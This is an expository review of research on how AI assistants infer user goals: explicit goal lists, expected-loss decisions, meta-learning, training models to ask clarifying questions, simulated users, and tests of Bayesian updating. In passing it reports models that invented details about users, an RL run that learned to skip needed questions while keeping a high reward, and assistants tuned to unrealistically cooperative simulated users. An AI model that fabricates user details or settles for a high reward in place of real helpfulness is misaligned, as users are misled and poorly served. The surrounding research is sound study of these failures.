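A belief stored only in a network's activations is hard to check. If an assistant instead wrote down the probability of each goal, such as "delete the old files, 0.8; archive them, 0.2", a user who wanted the files archived could see the mistake before they were deleted. Ma and colleagues built a system that uses a language model to help keep such a list. In their version of the assistance game, the user has a set of goals that can change during the conversation. Someone might start with "buy cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for 12 people, and then rule out dairy.

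After each round of conversation, the GOOD system ("goals from open-ended dialogue") uses a language model to propose new lists of the user's goals, including some goals the user hasn't stated, and to remove lists that no longer fit. In one version, the model picks the most likely list. In the other, it compares the lists in pairs. A list gets 2 points on its win score for each win and 2 points on its loss score for each loss, and when two lists seem equally likely, both get a smaller credit. The system adds 1 to each score to get α and β, then uses them to estimate the list's true rate of winning, with mean α / (α + β). It acts on a list once the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02.

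A list that has won two comparisons and lost none has a mean of 5/6, or about 0.83, which falls just short. A third win raises the mean to 7/8, or about 0.88, with a variance of 0.012, and the list passes.

These scores are easy to read, but they are not probabilities that the user has the goal. Two lists can both score above 0.85, and the variance shrinks as the system makes more comparisons, even if the user has said nothing new.

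Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding, with language models playing users who had written profiles. In every domain, at least one version matched or beat an assistant that worked from the full conversation without listing goals. Language models did the judging, but people also rated a subset from an earlier set of runs. The scores, out of 100, were:

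| Assistant | Grocery cart, people | Grocery cart, model | Robot actions, people | Robot actions, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 65.1 | 76.2 | 43.8 | 29.1 |
| GOOD, most likely list | 76.8 | 83.8 | 61.9 | 48.1 |
| GOOD, paired comparisons | 74.8 | 81.6 | 63.5 | 75.9 |

People preferred both versions of GOOD to the full-conversation assistant, but saw little difference between the two versions. Writing the goals down seems to have helped, while the numerical scores added little. But GOOD made more calls to language models and usually held longer conversations, so part of its advantage may come from extra computation and extra information from the user.

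The evidence that people benefit from reading the belief is weaker. GOOD scored far higher on interpretability, but the judge had instructions to treat the absence of visible goals as a failure, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the gap follows from this design. They leave user correction of the listed goals to future work. The language model that chooses GOOD's actions also receives the conversation, so the listed goals may not determine its choices.

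### Changing the stakes without retraining

When the belief is separate from the losses, a developer or user can change one without changing the other. Let b be the probability that the user wants the files deleted, L_d the loss from a wrong deletion and L_a the loss from a wrong archive. Deleting has the lower expected loss when (1 − b) × L_d < b × L_a, or equivalently when b > L_d / (L_d + L_a). If L_d is 20 and L_a is 1, the assistant should delete only if b is above 0.95, so at 0.8 it archives. If the user then turns on backups and L_d falls to 2, the threshold drops to 0.67, and the assistant should delete even though b is still 0.8.

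Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan, built a clarification system that lets users set the cost of questions in this way without any training. They say fine-tuned models typically assume fixed costs, but a developer could vary the costs during training and include them in the prompt. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) aims to make behaviour adjustable through training, using conversations between an assistant and a simulated user. With the explicit calculation, though, anyone can check how a change in costs will affect the decision. But the calculation needs an accurate b, and an assistant that reports 0.8 when the right figure is 0.6 would wrongly delete the files once backups were on.

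### When the model of the user is wrong

An explicit belief needs a set of possible goals, a prior over them and a model of how users behave, and any of these can be wrong. The AssistanceZero experiments show how much the user model matters. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated users and trained an assistant with each. Two of the simulated users had learned to build houses purely for reward, which is close to the common assumption that people act almost rationally. These two finished at least 99% of a house within ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. They also predicted real people's actions very badly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst when paired with the other simulated users.

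Simulated users that copied recorded human actions gave much better predictions, but they built too slowly because their small errors accumulated. The best assistants came from simulated users that combined imitation with planning. One of these finished 75% of a house in ten minutes and still predicted human actions well. So the problem is partly solvable, at least where researchers can record people doing the task and measure how well the model fits.

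Conversation is harder to model, and recent methods use a language model to play the user. Deng and colleagues warn that if this simulated user reveals the goal in response to generic questions, the assistant learns to get the reward without learning to ask useful questions. They therefore trained with a stricter simulated user, which gave information only in answer to specific and relevant questions. Real users may fall somewhere between the two.

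Language models now often supply the candidate goals and their probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues concede that trustworthy priors and user models may not be available, and note that a language model's own probabilities often change with irrelevant features such as typos and text length. Ma and colleagues do not claim that GOOD behaves optimally. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* offers guarantees, but for a formal repeated game rather than open conversation.

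The best reason to represent the belief explicitly, even if a language model provides everything in it, is that the model may know things it doesn't use unless prompted. Ma and colleagues found some support for this in a test with 30 multiple-choice questions. When the correct answer was among 20 candidate goals, comparing them in pairs found it every time, while asking the model to pick the most likely one succeeded about 60% of the time. But ranking can't find a goal that isn't among the candidates. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, paired comparison found the correct answer only 33% of the time, compared with 37% for a model that answered the question directly.

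## The case that the training objective decides the matter

On a third view, an assistant doesn't need an explicit list of goals. If training consists of many interactions, each with a hidden goal that determines the reward, a network should learn to act as though it kept and used a belief about the goal. A language model would then guess when it should ask because its developers trained it on the wrong objective, not because it lacks a component.

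### What a network learns from hidden goals

The theory behind this view comes from meta-learning, in which a system practises on many related tasks so that it can pick up a new one quickly. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, analysed networks with a memory. Training repeats a loop:

1. Draw a task θ from a prior and hide it from the network.
2. Reset the network's memory.
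3. Let the network act and observe the results for a number of steps.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to increase the reward, averaged over many such rounds.

After training, the parameters stay fixed and the network adapts to a new task only through its memory. For a language model, the conversation so far can serve as that memory.

Nobody applies Bayes' rule in this loop, but the sampling has the same effect. Suppose that 2,000 simulated users want their old files deleted and another 2,000 want them archived. As before, 40% of the first group and 10% of the second write "clean up the project folder". The network therefore meets this request 1,000 times, and in 800 of those conversations the user wants deletion. The belief of 0.8 is already in the training data as a frequency. Keep the losses of 20 for a wrong deletion and 1 for a wrong archive, add a cost of 0.5 for a question, and assume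 that users answer truthfully. The total losses over the 1,000 conversations are:

- always delete: 200 × 20 = 4,000
- always archive: 800 × 1 = 800
- always ask, then do what the user says: 1,000 × 0.5 = 500

Training for reward favours asking. If a question reduced the reward by 1 instead of 0.5, asking would lose 1,000 in total and training would favour archiving. Either way, the network learns the right decision without producing the number 0.8.

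Ortega and colleagues also explain that the memory must separate histories that call for different behaviour, but can merge the rest. For example, if a coin has an unknown bias and every bias is equally probable at the start, the best estimate of the probability of heads after t tosses with h heads is (h + 1) / (t + 2), which depends on the counts but not the order. When they trained a small network to predict tosses of such coins, its memory states formed a pattern very close to the ideal one, in which heads-then-tails leads to the same state as tails-then-heads.

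*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on prediction tasks and on bandits, games in which a player must discover which of several options gives the most reward. The trained networks behaved like exact Bayesian agents, and the internal computations of the two were similar enough for one to approximately simulate the other. Bandits are more relevant to assistance because trying an option can mean less reward now but provide information for later.

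### Imitating someone who knows the goal

A developer could use the same users and hidden goals but train the network to copy an expert who knows each goal. The expert has no reason to ask, so it just deletes or archives. The network can't see the goal, so it behaves like the sampled text predictor and deletes the files in four conversations out of five. Ortega and colleagues identify this as Thompson sampling, which means picking a goal at random, according to how probable one thinks each goal is, and acting on it. The network's average loss is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.36 per conversation, compared with 0.5 for asking. Thompson sampling can work well when an assistant gets many attempts and learns from its errors, but here the first error may be permanent.

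Copying such an expert's transcripts causes a further problem. The expert deletes a file only when the user wants it deleted, so a deletion in the transcripts is proof of the user's goal. A network that learns this pattern and then deletes one file on a guess will treat that deletion as proof and keep deleting. Ortega and colleagues avoid the error by letting the network choose the actions during training and using the expert only to show what the network should have done. The network then learns to infer the goal from the user's reactions and not from its own past actions. Another remedy is to use a teacher that isn't given the goal either, such as an exact Bayesian assistant that recommends flights.

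The theory describes the best possible network, which training may not find. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates the result for prediction, on the conditions that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training fully converges. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that it is a very strong assumption that training reaches the optimum. In Minecraft, model-free reinforcement learning did badly even with a hidden goal and the right reward.

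The learned behaviour is also optimal only for the goals and users that the network was trained on. Anyone who trains a network this way still needs a prior and a user model, but supplies them as training conversations.

### Teaching language models to ask

*Assistance with large language models* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2022) applied assistance games to GPT-3. Until then, researchers had tried them mainly in small grid worlds. The three researchers thought a model that learned implicitly when to ask would scale better than one that calculated the information gained from each question. Their training data came from AmbigQA, a set of trivia questions, many of them vague, that lists the clear questions each vague one could mean. Human labellers wrote a clarifying question for each of 611 vague questions, then answered it once for each intended meaning, which produced 1,771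 short dialogues. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these dialogues and 12,311 direct answers to clear questions.

In the test, a second copy of GPT-3, trained on the labellers' clarifications, simulated the user. On vague questions, the model gave the exact answer 16.1% of the time, compared with 14.0% for a version that could not ask. On clear questions the two did about equally well. The model failed to ask about 44.6% of the vague questions and asked needlessly about 1.2% of the clear ones. When the researchers cut the direct answers in the training data to 611, the model failed to ask only 7.1% of the time but asked needlessly 12.2% of the time. The rate of asking followed the mix of training examples, as one would expect from imitation, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues concede that nobody would know the right mix for a real application. The version trained on fewer direct answers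 also answered worst overall, probably because it had so little data.

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) replaced human examples with a measure of whether the questions had helped. The researchers paired everyday requests, such as for a book recommendation, with invented people, such as the owner of a struggling bistro in Brooklyn. GPT-4 saw the description of the person and wrote an ideal reply for each pair. Then a small model, Mistral 7B, held ten conversations for each pair, asking questions of a larger model, Mixtral, that played the person. The researchers kept the conversation that made the original Mistral most likely to give the ideal reply, and trained the questioner on it. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the new model's final replies to the original's in 72% of cases.

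Two variants show how sensitive this method is to the training target:

- When the researchers trained the model only on the questions, it forgot how to answer and kept asking.
- When they also trained it on GPT-4's ideal replies, it made up details about the person. GPT-4 had known those details, but the questions had not revealed them. This is what the theory predicts from imitating somebody who knows the goal.

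The successful version used the questioner's own replies. But training did not penalize questions, and the researchers set the length of each conversation at random, so the model learned what to ask but had little reason to learn when to stop asking.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, dealt directly with the decision to ask. Instead of having raters judge a clarifying question before anyone had answered it, they looked at what happened next:

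1. A model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer to a query.
2. For each answer that a user might be looking for, a simulated user responds to each clarifying question.
3. A model gives its final answer in the light of each response.
4. Every initial reply gets a score equal to the share of users who received the answer they expected. Ties go to the direct answer.

If two users mean different sports by "football", a direct answer can satisfy only one of them and scores at most 0.5, while a good clarifying question can score 1. The researchers trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring replies. A small trained model simulated the users during training, and GPT-4 simulated them in the test. Models that always asked a question did better when trained with labels based on these scores than with labels from a reward model trained on ordinary ratings. On F1, a 0-to-100 measure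 of agreement with the expected answers, Llama 2 scored 32.8 with the new labels and 28.3 with the reward model's, Llama 3 scored 36.5 and 30.9, and Gemma scored 33.9 and 29.5.

The gains were smaller when the model could choose whether to ask. Llama 2 asked for clarification on 56% of the queries, and its choices matched human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. A separate classifier matched human judgements 59.0% of the time but led to slightly worse answers. Zhang and colleagues think their model asked when asking would help and skipped ambiguous queries where it couldn't have used the reply. That would be sensible behaviour in an assistance game, but the model's answers were only 0.4 points of F1 better than the classifier's.

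### Rewarding the whole conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a reply by how the conversation goes over the next few turns. GPT-4o-mini plays the user in several simulated continuations, and the reply's score is the average reward for the resulting conversations. The reward adds success at the user's hidden task to another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty for length. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also removes common words, which the user hadn't requested, and another asks about the details first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, while the long-run reward strongly favoured the question.

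Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on this reward and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. With simulated users, the trained model's code passed 13.0% of tests, compared with 11.0% for the prompted model, and it solved 16.5% of the mathematics problems, compared with 12.5%. These are small gains on low scores. More interestingly, when a version trained only on coding conversations was given questions about passages of text, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. So the model had become better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, but it had also picked up a general habit of asking. The rating for engagement may have contributed, since it can reward unnecessary questions.

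In another study, 201 people wrote documents with one of the assistants. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

Later work confirms that a long-run reward doesn't guarantee the right policy. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests whether an assistant can work out which thing a user is referring to, and compares its questions with those of an oracle that asks as many as it needs. An untrained chat model asked in 51.9% of the cases that needed no question and didn't ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It would have earned more by never asking. Training helped a great deal, but in one run with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice episodes. By the end,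 it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that called for two or three, and still earned a reward of 0.881. Supervised fine-tuning, which copies examples, was better than a different reinforcement-learning method at asking the right number of questions in these harder cases. Even with the right objective, the optimiser seems to need to explore enough to find the longer strategies, and a high average reward can hide its failure to do so.

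### Simulated users and real ones

All of these methods have a language model play the user, so the assistant learns to help that model. Andukuri and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when other models played the user. The best win rate fell from 72% to 65% with one model and to 62% with another.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same reward and the same judges, and varied only the simulated user. The judges saw the user's goal but the assistant didn't, as the theory requires. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The 283 participants in a later comparison preferred the assistant trained with the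 role-playing model to the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1% of the time.

The first assistant's reward with its own simulator rose during training, so it had learned something. Suh and colleagues think it adapted to a partner who is unusually predictable, cooperative and clear. Making the role-playing model impatient or giving it other personas helped in automated tests but didn't close the gap, and neither did using a larger model. A larger fine-tuned simulator did produce a better assistant.

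Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing model, and their assistant did please real people. Both results can be right because the tasks, rewards and base models differed, but only Suh and colleagues isolated the effect of the simulator.

Other work suggests the mismatch is widespread. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models weren't necessarily more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap for 24 simulators on coding and writing, though combining simulators with different strengths narrowed it.

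This objection is serious, but an explicit belief also depends on a user model. A developer can replace the user model in an explicit system but would have to retrain a trained policy.

### Changed costs and conversations that continue

To keep a trained policy from asking too much when questions become expensive, *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* varies the costs stated in the prompt during training. The assistant can answer, ask, or cover several interpretations at once, and its reward is

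accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer),

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 30 points, the assistant should ask when α is 20 and not when it is 40. After training, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters adjusted its behaviour in this way, including for costs it had not met in training. Strong models that received the same costs and instructions without the training did not.

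A lucky guess at one user's meaning can earn a high reward, so the training method picks the sequence of actions that does best on average across all the meanings of a query. But it treats those meanings as equally probable. Someone who asks how many basketball championships Louisville has won may mean the men's or the women's team, and real users probably don't divide evenly between the two. The model therefore learns to follow the stated costs under a prior that the researchers chose for convenience.

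The training objective also leaves out the harm from a wrong action. It penalizes extra questions and extra words, and a wrong answer only lowers the accuracy score. A model trained this way gets no practice treating an irreversible deletion differently from a mistake that takes a minute to fix.

Most of these set-ups also end once the assistant answers. Krasheninnikov et al. and Zhang et al. allow a single question before the final answer. In an assistance game, the user can see the files disappear and write "wait", and the assistant can learn from that. An assistant whose training stops at the answer gains nothing by starting with the files that are easiest to restore, because no simulated user gets the chance to object. Wu et al. and Suh et al. let the conversation continue, but their assistants produce text, which a dissatisfied user can ignore.

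## Whether language models update on evidence about a user as Bayes' rule requires

To learn from what a user does, such as writing "wait", an assistant has to change its belief by about the right amount. Researchers can test this from behaviour alone by giving a model evidence one piece at a time and comparing its answers with those that follow from Bayes' rule.

### What correct updating looks like

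A single message can mislead an assistant, but more evidence should help on average. If the assistant updates correctly, reading a message never lowers its expected performance, because it could have ignored the message.

The order of the evidence shouldn't matter when the observations are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally probable. If a user has fixed tastes and makes a series of separate choices, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of those choices under each goal, and the product is the same in any order. Messages in a conversation often aren't exchangeable. "Delete them" followed by "no, archive them" means something different when the order is reversed, so a model that responds to the order of such messages isn't making a mistake.

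Finally, today's belief should equal the average of the beliefs the assistant might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its probability. This is the martingale property. In the project-folder example, the assistant's belief in deletion is 0.8, and the user's next message mentions the recycle bin with probability 0.30 if they want deletion and 0.05 if they want an archive. The overall probability of a mention is 0.25, and the belief in deletion becomes:

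- after a mention: 0.8 × 0.30 / 0.25 = 0.96
- after no mention: 0.8 × 0.70 / 0.75 ≈ 0.747

The assistant's average belief after the update is 0.25 × 0.96 + 0.75 × 0.747 = 0.80, the same as before. If it had expected its belief to rise, it would already have had a reason to raise it. The message is still useful because, on average, the belief rises to 0.811 among users who want deletion and falls to 0.757 among those who want an archive. The assistant doesn't know which kind of user it has, and the changes cancel out when weighted by how likely each kind is.

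*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tests language-model agents by checking whether an agent's current belief predicts the next change in that belief, which it would not if the agent followed Bayes' rule. An agent is entrenched if its strong beliefs tend to grow stronger, and it overreacts if they tend to weaken.

A single answer is weak evidence of how a model will update. Suppose one observer has seen a coin land heads once in 2 tosses, another has seen 50 heads in 100, and both began by considering every bias equally likely. Both now give heads a probability of 0.5. After 16 more tosses with 12 heads, the first should move to 0.70 and the second only to about 0.53. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes tests of this kind, in which a language model reads a record of tosses, then 8, 16 or 32 new ones, and predicts the next toss.

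### Five rounds of booking flights

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how language models update their beliefs about a user's preferences. A language model acted as a booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it saw three flights, recommended one, and then learned which one the user preferred.

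Each flight had a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. The model read these as ordinary text, but the simulation scaled each from 0 to 1. The user had a hidden weight for each feature (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), and a negative weight meant a preference for low values. A flight's reward was the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight, and the user chose the flight with the highest reward. There are 5⁴ = 625 combinations of weights, which gives 624 possible users after leaving out the one whose weights are all 0.

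For example, suppose two flights differ only in price and duration. The slow one has a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.8, and the fast one has a price of 0.6 and a duration of 0.2. If a user's weights are −1 on price and −0.5 on duration, these features contribute −0.6 to the slow flight's reward and −0.7 to the fast one's, so the user takes the slow flight. If the weights are swapped, the features contribute −0.9 and −0.5, so the user takes the fast flight. One choice therefore rules out some of the 624 users but usually leaves many.

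Because the list of users is short, Qiu and colleagues could compute the optimal updates exactly. Their Bayesian Assistant starts by giving every user on the list the same probability. After each choice, it rules out the users who would have chosen differently, then recommends the flight with the highest reward under the average weights of those who remain. After each round, the researchers tested the Bayesian Assistant and eight language models on 100 new sets of flights, without telling them whether their answers were right. They also had 720 people play the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. A random choice would be right 33% of the time.

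| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

The smallest models barely improved after the first round. A 2024 workshop version of the work, *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?*, also reported flat performance for the Gemma 2 family. But in each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model improved more. Llama 3 70B gained 13 points, compared with 8 for people and 23 for the Bayesian Assistant, so it would be too strong to conclude that untrained models don't update at all.

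A model can also have correct beliefs about a user and still choose the wrong flight. When Qiu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user in words, it picked the right flight only 38% of the time. The scores in the first two columns therefore reflect both poor inference and poor choices. To separate the two, the researchers asked models how much the user cared about each feature and had an ordinary program use the answers to choose the flight. After five rounds, this method was right 48% of the time for Gemma 2 9B, 50% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models had evidently learned something about the user that their recommendations didn't reflect, but even when a program chose for them, they scored far below 81%.

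Gemma 2 9B's recommendations stayed between 36% and 39% correct when it was asked to think step by step, given plain numbers instead of text, or replaced with the version without post-training. After 30 rounds, its recommendations were no better than after five, and the program that used its stated beliefs was less accurate than after five, at 43%. When the sets of flights revealed a lot about the user, the Bayesian Assistant became almost perfect, but Gemma's accuracy did not improve.

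### When a good prior hides the lack of updating

Google Research's summary of the work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, explains that untrained models often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That rule does badly in the simulation, where users are as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones, but much better with real people.

Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose one of three flights in each of five rounds. The untrained models did well with these users from the start but didn't improve as they saw more choices. In a separate check, Gemma's accuracy on simulated users rose from 37% to about 60% when the researchers limited those users' preferences to ones that real people had reported. Gemma was less accurate for users whose preferences were further from its prior.

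An assistant of this kind could satisfy most of its users and still fail the ones who differ from the majority, however many times they show what they want. An average satisfaction score wouldn't reveal this, so a developer has to look at unusual users or measure whether accuracy rises over a conversation.

### Learning from guesses instead of right answers

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on 6,240 simulated interactions, ten for each user. One version of each model learned to give the user's true choice. The other learned to copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, many of which were wrong, especially in the early rounds. The accuracy of each version after five rounds was:

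| Model | Untrained | Trained on true choices | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Models trained either way improved as the rounds went on. Gemma trained on the guesses went from 57% after one round to 76% after five, close to the Bayesian Assistant's 58% and 81%. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, found that shuffling the order of the earlier rounds did not significantly change the accuracy of either trained version of Gemma.

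The models learned more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, some of which were wrong, than from the user's true choices. In theory, true choices should be enough. A model that learned perfectly from them would assign each choice the right probability given the evidence, and its most probable answer, which is the one Qiu and colleagues scored, would be an excellent guess. But the true choice in an early round depends on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed, so it is partly random given the model's input, while the Assistant's guess depends only on evidence in that input. This probably explains part of the difference, though noise should matter less with more data, and Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added examples.

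Experiments with Gemma ruled out two simpler explanations for why learning from the Bayesian Assistant helps. One was that mistakes of any kind keep a model from memorising its training examples. Training on true choices with 40% replaced by random wrong ones gave only 45% accuracy after five rounds. The other was that the Bayesian Assistant passed on a prior that happened to match the simulated users. Gemma still reached 71% when the Bayesian Assistant started from Gemma's own skewed prior, and 66% when it started from the opposite prior.

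The training also carried over to other tasks. When choosing hotels, Gemma was right 37% of the time without training, 53% after training on true choices of flights and 66% after training on the guesses. On a shopping task with real product descriptions, where a user might want a machine-washable shirt in a particular size, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. It is hard to list every preference a shopper might have, so there was no exact Bayesian solution to copy. Gemma trained directly on shopping reached 84%, which suggests that the flight training taught much of the skill but not all of it. Some of what carried over may have been skill at comparing options, since the untrained model was bad at that too.

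With the 500 real people, the models trained on guesses beat the Bayesian Assistant. People's choices matched their stated preferences only about 60% of the time. The Bayesian Assistant's user model allows no errors, so a single careless choice makes it permanently rule out the person's true preferences. Gemma had learned a version of the same method that tolerates errors better. In simulations, Gemma was more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant when users made the wrong choice between 10% and 60% of the time.

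### When a model continues its own data

An earlier line of work tested the martingale property without any user. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, had language models continue a set of data and checked whether their predictions drifted. The coin version worked as follows:

1. The model reads the results of 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time.
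2. It continues the record with 25 or 100 tosses of its own, and the researchers repeat this many times.
3. The researchers check whether the average share of heads stays the same along the continuation, and whether each toss is as closely related to distant tosses as to the next one.
4. They compare the results with the range that an exact Bayesian model produces.

The invented tosses contain no new information about the coin, so the model should be as likely to write heads at the end as at the beginning. Falck and colleagues call a drift in this probability an "introspective hallucination", because the model's own outputs change its prediction. They imagine a company that has a language model predict the results for the remaining 50 patients halfway through a drug trial, to decide whether to end it early. If the predictions drift, the conclusion about the drug can depend on the order in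 which the model predicts the results.

In the continuations of 25 tosses, most models stayed within the Bayesian range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more common with 100 tosses. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

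Falck and colleagues also measured whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the Bayesian rate as they saw more coin tosses. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues suggest that post-training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coins.

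They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. As they acknowledge, a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long continuation. If a model has a 1% chance of error on each toss, it makes at least one error in 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss continuations. A model could therefore respond correctly to the data in its prompt and still fail a test that uses long continuations.

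The test also assumes that the model treats the tosses as exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. But a language model is trained on many sequences in which order does matter, including lists that people made up to look random. A Bayesian who thought the record of tosses might be such a list would also make predictions that change along the sequence. Those predictions would be wrong about the coin because of the Bayesian's prior, not because of bad updating. Either way, the predictions are unreliable for a person who knows that the order is irrelevant. A later review, *Everything Is Prediction*, reports that language models pass these tests only in part and that the order of the examples in a prompt affects their predictions.

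The drift matters when an assistant writes a lot between the user's messages. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the user wanting the files deleted, then drafts a long plan for deleting them. If that probability has risen to 0.95 by the end, the extra confidence comes from the assistant's own text. Working through a problem can legitimately change the assistant's belief, because it may notice something it had missed in the user's message, but the direction of the change shouldn't be predictable.

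### Small networks that match the exact answer

The transformers that Agarwal and colleagues trained on puzzles behaved very differently from these large models. One puzzle was the hidden pairing of inputs and outputs. In another, a process moved among five hidden states and emitted a symbol at each step. The transition and emission probabilities were new in every sequence, and the network had to track how probable each state was. Tracking these states resembles following a user whose goal can change during a conversation, while the pairing puzzle resembles narrowing down a fixed goal.

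A transformer with 2.68 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Gemma 2 9B, learned the tracking task. Agarwal and colleagues found that the uncertainty in its predictions differed from the exact Bayesian value by an average of 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training. The average error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 bits at 50. Relabelling the hidden states barely changed the error, as one would expect if the network had learned the procedure instead of associations with particular labels.

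The results depended on the type of network. An LSTM, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a memory of fixed size, matched the transformer on the pairing puzzle, with an error of about 0.009 bits. On the tracking task, its error was 0.41 bits, compared with 0.049 for a transformer in the same comparison. So a network may accumulate evidence about something fixed but fail to track something that changes.

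A model can score almost perfectly on familiar cases and still fail on longer sequences. Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer with attention, the mechanism that lets it look back at earlier parts of the sequence, switched off in its top two layers. At 20 steps its error was only 0.0016 bits, so it looked Bayesian. At 50 steps its error was 1.79 bits, compared with 2.32 bits for total ignorance about the five states.

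### Why both results can hold

The small transformers and the large language models learned from different data. Agarwal and colleagues trained each small network on a fresh example of one kind of puzzle at every step, then tested it on the same kind. The proof that the best predictor is Bayesian applies to exactly this situation. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains that a Bayes-optimal predictor adapts fastest on average over the tasks it was trained on. The proof does not guarantee Bayesian predictions on a task that is rare among billions of pages of text, and records of one traveller's choices among triples of flights are presumably rare. A model can handle such records with a crude rule and still predict text very well overall, because the rule adds very little to its overall loss.

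Qiu and colleagues' training experiment supports this explanation. The same Gemma model that had ignored the evidence came close to the exact solution after a short course of training, so neither its size nor its design had prevented it from using the evidence. The Bayesian Assistant also rules out possible users by the same kind of inference that the small transformers performed on the pairing puzzle, where each revealed pair eliminates the hidden rules that don't fit. Agarwal and colleagues claim only that transformers can do this sort of elimination and track hidden states, not that they can do Bayesian inference in general, such as deciding which of several quite different models explains the data.

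This favours the view that training matters more than a separate component for beliefs, but it is less favourable to the claim that ordinary training is already enough. The negative results, however, come from older and mostly small models. Falck and colleagues tested GPT-4 and its predecessors. The strongest language models in Qiu and colleagues' comparison were Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5 32B, and none of the eight they tested belongs to the later generation that developers train to reason at length before answering. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether Bayesian teaching would help larger models or models of that generation. Performance in their table improves steadily with model size, which is a reason not to assume that the frontier models of 2026 would fail in the same way.

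A current model that can run code might solve the flight task by writing the Bayesian Assistant, since the program only has to check 624 possible users. That would be a success at updating, but it would depend on somebody having described all the possible preferences in advance. The evidence in these tests is also unusual, because the user in the flight task never explains a choice, while people mostly tell a chat assistant what they want. Models are trained on far more explanations than tables of choices, so a model could be much better at updating on "that's too expensive" than on a user's choice of the cheaper flight.

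## How language models compare with Bayesian observers at inferring goals

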